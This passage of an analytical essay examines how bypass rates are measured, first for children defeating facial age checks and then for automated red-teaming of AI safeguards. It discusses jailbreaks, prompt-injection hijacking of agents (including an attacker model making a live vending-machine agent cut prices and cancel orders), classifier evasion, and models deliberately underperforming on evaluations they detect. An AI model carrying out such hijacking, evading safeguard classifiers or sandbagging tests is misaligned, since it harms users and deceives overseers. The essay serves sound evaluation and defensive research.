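Nobody in the published quotations mentions grey hair or painted wrinkles, which made up half of the single changes that Shen and colleagues tested. Children may have used these methods without telling anyone, but both would be harder to apply than a moustache and, judging by the simulated conversion rates, less effective than a beard. It is reasonable to include them in a study of what age estimators respond to, but they would deserve very little weight in a forecast of what happens on a real website.

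The two simulation studies left out old presentation attacks that use photographs, recordings or other people's faces. Tests of spoof detectors cover photographs and recordings, but nobody has combined those results with the results for drawn disguises to estimate how a complete age check would perform. The simulation studies also didn't treat lighting or expression as an attack, and they judged each edited image once, whereas a child can look at the result, adjust the disguise and try again.

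According to DSIT, 37% of children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 34% had chosen one because the check was easy to get past. Making one product harder to fool could therefore send children to services with weaker checks or none, and a test of that product would measure only its improvement.

### Why the reports give no success rate

Neither survey gives a success rate per attempt, because neither counts both attempts and successes. Internet Matters asked what children had done to get access but, according to the published wording, not whether each attempt had worked. DSIT asked about success but counted children, not attempts. It found that 53% of children had ever tried and 39% had succeeded at least once, so 74% of those who tried had succeeded. The same 74% would result if every child tried once and 74% of attempts worked, or if every child tried six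 times and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of working (1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%).

The DSIT figure also combines tick boxes with facial checks. Among children who had got past some check, 37% had encountered facial age estimation, but the survey doesn't show how many of them had got past it.

Focus groups are even less suited to counting. Participants may leave out a beard that failed because it makes a less interesting story than one that worked. The Australian researchers note that children often laughed while telling these stories, and that groups can pressure members to conform. Few accounts identify the product, and none gives its settings, so nobody can repeat the attempt.

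The surveys also depend on children's memory and candour. Internet Matters warns that children may have been thinking of events before the new rules took effect, although the question covered only two months. Parents usually started both surveys and then handed the device to the child, who may have suspected that the parent would read the answers. In the DSIT survey, about four in ten of the children who said they had got past a check by changing their apparent location had not earlier reported ever using a VPN. Some had probably changed a region setting instead. DSIT also suggests that the later question may have reassured children that nobody would share their answers.

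Parents' and children's answers also differ. In the DSIT survey, 25% of parents knew that their child had got past a check, while 39% of children said they had. Only 4% of the children said that a parent had actively helped, compared with the 17% of parents who told Internet Matters they had. These gaps show how much a figure can depend on whom researchers ask, but they don't prove that either group was untruthful, because the surveys differ in ages, timing and wording.

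Tracking software avoids some of these problems. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a study that recorded the sites children aged 8 to 14 visited between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Of all the visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children gave up or moved on, but the software couldn't record what they saw or whether they tried to fool a check. Only a platform could count every attempt, using its own logs, and it still couldn't tell from them which of the successful users were children.

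### A threshold of 25 and a shift of 3.6 years

Many services set a challenge age, a threshold well above the legal limit, such as 25 for a limit of 18. In the test by Shen and colleagues, a drawn beard raised age estimates by an average of 3.6 years, which would lift an estimate of 17 past 18 but not past 25.

A 3.6-year increase in estimated age gets a face past a threshold of 18 if the original estimate was between 14.4 and 18, as it will be for many teenagers if the model is accurate. With a threshold of 25, the original estimate has to be at least 21.4, so the beard helps only children whose age the model already overestimates by several years.

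The example in the table assumes that age estimates for an unaltered face follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years, and that the beard always adds 3.6 years.

| True age | Passes at 18, no beard | Passes at 18, with beard | Passes at 25, no beard | Passes at 25, with beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 21% | under 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 15 | 16% | 58% | 0.04% | 1.6% |
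| 17 | 37% | 81% | 0.4% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 cuts a bearded 15-year-old's chance of passing from 58% to 1.6%. But the few minors who still pass are more likely to be disguised. If half of the 17-year-olds who tried wore a beard, the bearded ones would make up 69% of those who passed at a threshold of 18 and 95% at 25.

The averages make the product look more robust than it would be against an actual attacker. A beard shifted MiVOLO's estimate for one 12-year-old by 20 years, more than any shift in the table. The four simulated changes together added 7.7 years on average, which in the same example would give a 17-year-old a 46% chance of passing an age threshold of 25. Some models also overestimate teenagers' ages even without a disguise.

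Repeated attempts raise the chances further. A bearded 17-year-old with a 7% chance on each of ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of passing at least once. Attempts by the same child with the same beard won't be independent, so the true figure should be lower, though a child who changes something each time may come closer to 52%. One 12-year-old girl told Internet Matters that a platform that detected she was under age locked her out for only ten minutes at a time. AVPA recommends limits on retries, which would reduce the benefit of repeated attempts without changing the age estimator.

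Some services use facial age estimation without a challenge age. Ofcom demanded information from 32 services in December 2025. All but two of the pornography services that used facial age estimation applied a challenge age. But of the five social media services that put particular content behind an age check, four used facial age estimation without a challenge age. Several of the four dating services did the same. The threshold of 18 used by Shen and colleagues was therefore realistic for some products at the time. The dating services have since begun to introduce challenge ages.

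### Live faces, second proofs and account histories

Ofcom recommends a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, to stop children from using still images of adults. Two of the four dating services had no such check when they replied. Tests on edited photographs do not include the liveness check.

AVPA argues that neither a cartoon character nor a drawn moustache should get past a credible liveness check, and that a system they can fool would not pass certification. The argument is stronger for the cartoon, because a child with a drawn moustache is a live person, as is an older brother who does the scan for his sister. Detecting the moustache would take a spoof detector that also looks for makeup, and certification is little evidence of how a system handles attacks that the laboratory didn't try.

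AVPA also objects to counting false birthdays as failures of age-checking technology, since a site that relies on a typed date has no such technology. That objection is fair to the makers of age estimators. AVPA's claim that the focus-group tricks are a small subset of all bypasses is weaker, because the Internet Matters survey it cites did not measure most of those tricks. DSIT's 6% supports the claim better, although it came later and it is unclear what group it is a percentage of.

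Services often ask users who fail a face scan for an identity document, and a child who can't pass that check with a false beard may pass it with someone else's document. In the surveys, children report borrowing ID at least as often as using disguises, so a stricter face threshold may lead more of them to try borrowing. Matching the document's photograph to the user's face makes this harder, though a willing parent can still complete both steps for the child.

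Other services look at the account as well as the face. Four of the social media services in Ofcom's sample estimate age from a user's activity and ask for stronger proof when the signals conflict with the stated age. In principle, this could identify a child long after a disguise has fooled the face check. But in some cases, the number of users these services treated as children was consistently lower than Ofcom's estimate of how many children used them. Ofcom also counted people who use a service without logging in, which may explain part of the difference, but it still concludes that some services may have missed a significant proportion of children.

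It is hard to measure how many children get past the age checks on dating services. Between July and November 2025, the services identified as under 18 fewer than 0.04% of the users who had completed a check. The rate could be low because the checks work or because the services seldom detect the children who pass. Separate tracking data supports the second explanation. In December, 12% of 15-to-17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new rules. The December figure is based on only 118 teenagers, so a fall of a third could have gone unnoticed. But visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some got past the checks.

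### What the extra layers cost adults

Every increase in the threshold sends more adults to a second check. With the same assumed error of three years, a threshold of 18 would stop 25% of 20-year-olds, 1% of 25-year-olds and almost no 30-year-olds. A threshold of 25 would stop 95% of 20-year-olds, 50% of 25-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds. Adults who are stopped can still get in with other proof of age, if they have it and are willing to show it.

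Ofcom's figures from services in use don't show what share of adults were wrongly turned away. On average, services judged 57.8% of users who completed a check to be over 18 or over the service's challenge age. The remaining 42.2% includes children, adults who look under 25 and adults whose age the software got badly wrong, and Ofcom can't tell how many went on to pass a second check. A count of successful appeals would help, but only six of the 32 services supplied one, and many offer no appeal.

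For services that buy age checks from outside companies, the median cost is about £0.06 per check. Services lose more when adults decline to take them. One pornography service withdrew a digital identity option after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it. Across about 21,000 adult sites, including many without checks, estimated daily visits fell by roughly a third after the rules took effect. Ofcom's data can't distinguish children who were kept out from adults who failed a check, refused to take one or were already using a VPN.

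## What carries over to automated red-teaming of AI safeguards

AI chat services also depend on deployed classifiers, just as age checks do. A safeguard classifier is a model that screens what users send to an AI system or what the system returns, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. People try to fool it with text. A jailbreak is a message meant to get an answer that the system is supposed to refuse. In automated red-teaming, testers have a language model write jailbreaks, much as some testers have an image editor draw beards on photographs. Often another model then judges whether each attack worked, and the tester reports an attack success rate.

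Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard of this kind for the company's chat model, Claude. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had Claude generate example messages and answers of each kind. It used these examples to train one classifier for users' messages and another for Claude's answers. It then tested the safeguard with 10,000 generated jailbreaks, of which 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers running.

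The 4.4% poorly predicts real-world success, for some of the same reasons that a conversion rate for drawn beards does. The model that judges the answers can also be wrong, which is a source of error the beard rate doesn't have.

### Text attacks and mock environments

Text attacks don't have to be printed or photographed, so an attacker can send exactly the characters that the tester sent, and the fabrication and capture gaps largely disappear. The gaps should return for AI systems that take camera input, such as a robot or an assistant that reads photographed pages, because an attack on these has to work despite the effects of printing, distance and lighting. This is an inference from studies of image classifiers.

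Similar gaps also affect tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a browser. An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Testers can't try this on strangers' mailboxes, so they build mock ones.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four mock environments: an office, a travel service, a chat workspace and a bank. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks developed in the mock office also worked in the other three. CAISI infers that real attackers may succeed without knowing the details of their target's environment. But all four environments come from the same test suite, so the result is weaker evidence that the attacks would work on a real company's mailbox. An agent may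 also behave differently if it recognises a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect.

*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT‑Red practised on a simulated copy of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item, to have a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. This shows that an attack rehearsed in simulation can work on a live agent. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks worked in the simulation but failed on the real agent, so we can't tell how often success in simulation carries over.

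### Fooling the whole service

The system gap remains, because a jailbreak has to get past the model's training to refuse and then past any classifiers. By Anthropic's two figures, a tester who attacked Claude alone would have overstated success against the guarded system by a factor of nearly 20 (86 ÷ 4.4). If every attack that beat the guarded system would also have beaten Claude alone, the classifiers let through about 5% of the attacks that Claude failed to refuse.

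The 4.4% may itself be too low, because Anthropic generated both the training examples and the test attacks. It wrote some training examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and the test included many of the most effective known attacks. Age estimators retrained on drawn overlays had a similar advantage when the test used the same overlays. The test also included attacks designed to get around classifiers, and these should reduce the problem.

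Anthropic therefore also had people attack the guarded system. For a week in February 2025, 339 participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got answers to all eight, and one did so with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across all the questions. That is one success among 339 people, or among more than 300,000 chats, and neither rate is comparable with the 4.4%, which is a share of single generated prompts.

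Nobody had passed all eight questions by the end of the fifth day, so Anthropic would have reported no complete success if it had planned a five-day demonstration with the same system and participants.

Anthropic names two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them. These differences suggest that real attacks on the same system would succeed less often, but a determined attacker may spend much longer than a week.

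Anthropic has since tested a newer version, in which a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours.

Outside testers also depend on transfer when they develop attacks on one model and try them on another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester who develops attacks on a weak surrogate should therefore expect them to do worse on a robust product, as the road-sign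 patches did on commercial cars.

### Generated attacks and real users' attacks

A model that writes attacks can settle on a few that work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report that earlier automated methods usually produced varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both. They rewarded their attacking model for differing from its past attempts. Training doesn't automatically make attacks more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the best trained models. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

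*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversation. But Anthropic's attack generator was meant to produce long attacks spread over several messages. Such attacks may be a good guide to what a skilled attacker could do, but they probably don't represent everyday attempts. A test of age checks has a similar limitation if it leaves out people who use someone else's face.

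*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tried to approximate the real mix of jailbreaks. It took jailbreaks from a public website where users voted on them, and sampled each day's set in proportion to net votes. This is better than weighting every jailbreak equally, but people can vote for a jailbreak without using it, and the site doesn't include methods that attackers keep private.

How much the mix of attacks matters depends on how much their success rates differ. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed a contest in which participants used seven families of jailbreak, with the most popular family accounting for 51% of the dialogues. The families' success rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2%. Any mix of the seven would have an overall success rate within that range, so getting the mix wrong could change the overall rate by less than a factor of two.

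Attacks can succeed much more often when attackers adapt them to their target. In CAISI's mock office, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for the agent's model, and tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

Safeguard classifiers can also do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. The classifier that scored highest on the published prompts, at 91.0%, got only 33.8% of the new ones right. It may have learned the published prompts or their style, but the new prompts were less openly harmful, so part of the drop could be due to their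 difficulty.

The same question arises when generated prompts get past a classifier more often than human-written ones. *NodeSyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating test questions on subjects such as self-harm, found that one safeguard classifier passed 13.69% of human-written questions as safe and 56.35% of generated ones. The harmful purpose of the generated questions may be harder to detect, or fewer of them may be harmful. In either case, a model can still give a harmless answer to a question that gets past the classifier.

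### From one try to a hundred

Most attackers can try again, and whether a tester counts single tries or eventual successes can change the result completely. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

Both figures describe the same system. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule, under which an attack counts only if every try succeeds. By that rule, a 2% chance per try gives a 0.04% chance of success over two tries.

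The 87% figure is correct only if every request has the same 2% chance of success on every try. A model may refuse some requests almost every time and answer others readily. The table shows three invented sets of requests, each with an average first-try success rate of 2%.

| Chance of success per try | After 1 try | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 87% |
| 4% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 49% |
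| 100% for one request in 50, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

Repeated attempts at the same request, like repeated age checks, may not be independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and the service can block the account.

CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts to hijack an agent by trying attacks on five tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%.

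Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences between requests. They estimate how the chance of success varies across a set of requests, then predict the success rate after N tries from the rate after a smaller number n:

success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests are nearly immune to the attack. If the attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000 tries. If every try had the same chance of success on every request, the prediction would be over 99.9%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which the average success rate over many requests typically rises more slowly than the rate for any single request.

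Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their method still assumes that tries on the same request are independent, and its estimates apply only to the requests, attack, target and judge used to produce them.

They also found that more tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against one model, the attack that was weaker on a single try overtook the other within 15 tries.

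### Automated and human attackers

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied a website run by their company, Dreadnode, where users try to break protected models, for example by making one reveal a secret. Only 1.97% of 214,271 tries succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they attempted. They averaged about 32 tries per challenge, and 32 independent tries, each with a 1.97% chance of success, would solve a challenge 47% of the time. The match is not good evidence that the tries were independent, because errors can cancel in an average, as they did in AdvScene's overall score. Here, the success rate per try ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, and one user made 37,698 tries.

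When users automated at least part of their attack, they solved 69.5% of challenges, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. But automated sessions averaged 472.5 tries and manual ones 8.0, so much of the advantage could come from persistence. The difference in tries is partly due to the researchers using the number of tries to help decide which sessions were automated. They acknowledge that users have more reason to automate hard challenges, and users who can automate may also be more skilled.

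OpenAI reports a larger difference. In an internal copy of an earlier contest, GPT‑Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT‑Red wasn't trained on these scenarios, which makes the result more convincing. But OpenAI doesn't state how many tries each side had, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to skill.

Published comparisons sometimes give one attack far more attempts than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a paper that reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, while the older one had a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

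Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending an older model 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, without a jailbreak, and collecting 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for a single response and 88% for its best jailbreak, although its judge was not identical. A new jailbreak should at least do better than repeating the plain request the same number of times.

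Some of the 160 requests were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break the rules it was meant to test, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Counting an answer to an acceptable request as a successful attack is like saying a 19-year-old who passes an adults-only check has fooled it.

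### When the judge is wrong

Reading every answer is slow, so testers usually have a language model decide which ones are harmful. If r is the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that this judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

t × r + f × (1 − r).

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

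Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. An attack that never works could then appear to succeed on most requests if it gets 100 tries at each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covered five attack methods and four models, and had people label 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate relied on many tries. It had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful.

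The study also ran four other judges on the labelled answers, and their accuracy was close to chance. Their accuracy on all answers may be higher, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, leaving mostly difficult cases. Because of this filtering, the study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes made the same mistake. The study instead recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as a success.

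Even the human labels don't show that an answer was dangerous, because the labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply. They could label an answer harmful when its instructions wouldn't work.

Judges can overcount or undercount harmful answers. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safeguard for models that take spoken input, checked its judge against people on 500 answers and found 43 false alarms and three misses, so the judge overstated the share of unsafe answers in that sample by eight percentage points. But Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. They warn that low measured attack success "could create a false sense of security".

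Some tests hardly need a judge. Dreadnode's website can check whether a user has obtained the secret, and testers can look in a log to see whether an agent changed a price. Judge error may therefore affect tests of agents less than tests of chat models, although tests of agents depend more on mock environments.

### Finding failures and measuring safety

Generated attacks are useful because they can expose a failure before anyone is harmed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tests attacks on a simulation of the company's browser agent. The attacker has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI used the attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all users.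 For finding failures early, it doesn't matter whether the attacks resemble those that criminals usually try.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's safeguard of the same name, reports that training on every successful generated attack led classifiers to block too many harmless messages. Anthropic had to filter the attacks, and it balanced them with harmless questions about the same subjects.

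A low success rate may reflect only the attacks in the test. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT‑Red's attacks. It measured success in environments kept out of training, but used the same attacker. For one class of attack that an early version of GPT‑Red discovered, OpenAI says only that the success rate is now below 10%. CAISI's results in the mock office show how misleading a test with familiar attacks can be.

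A result of zero can also tell us very little if the harm is rare. Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts favours one harm rate over a rate twice as high. The clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence.

The choice of attack matters as well as the number of prompts. In another of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the attack succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would provide no information, so a high success rate alone does not make an attack a good test.

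These positions are compatible as long as the attacks keep exposing weaknesses to repair. Once the attacks stop working, it is hard to tell whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only trained the model to resist that particular attacker. An independent team with new attacks could help determine which. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

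### What a red-team report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming can provide an "existence proof" without measuring a success rate. A report making such a claim should identify the version of the product, the safeguards that were running and the date. It should also say what the attacker achieved, how often the attack worked when the tester repeated it, and whether the result was checked by a person or against a log. The developer needs the full attack to reproduce it, but the public report can leave it out.

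A ranking claim requires the same requests, number of tries and counting rule for everything compared. If the report ranks systems, it should also say whether the testers put equal effort into adapting attacks to each one, since a system that faced only familiar attacks will look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. The ranking can change with the number of tries, so the report should give results for one try and for several larger numbers.

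A report that claims a rate has to state whose attempts the rate describes and where the attack mix came from. Evaluators should test the complete product, correct for judge errors, and give a range that reflects the number of separate requests and attacks as well as the number of tries. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each task, because an average can combine sending a harmless email with stealing a user's files. As with spoof detectors, the report should also give the share of harmless requests that the system refused.

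If no attack succeeded, the report should state what success rate the test could have missed. After 520 independent failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%, or 5,700 successes per million similar attempts. If nobody knows how common each kind of attack is in real use, the testers can still publish a rate for each kind, and the company that runs the product can weight those rates using its own logs.
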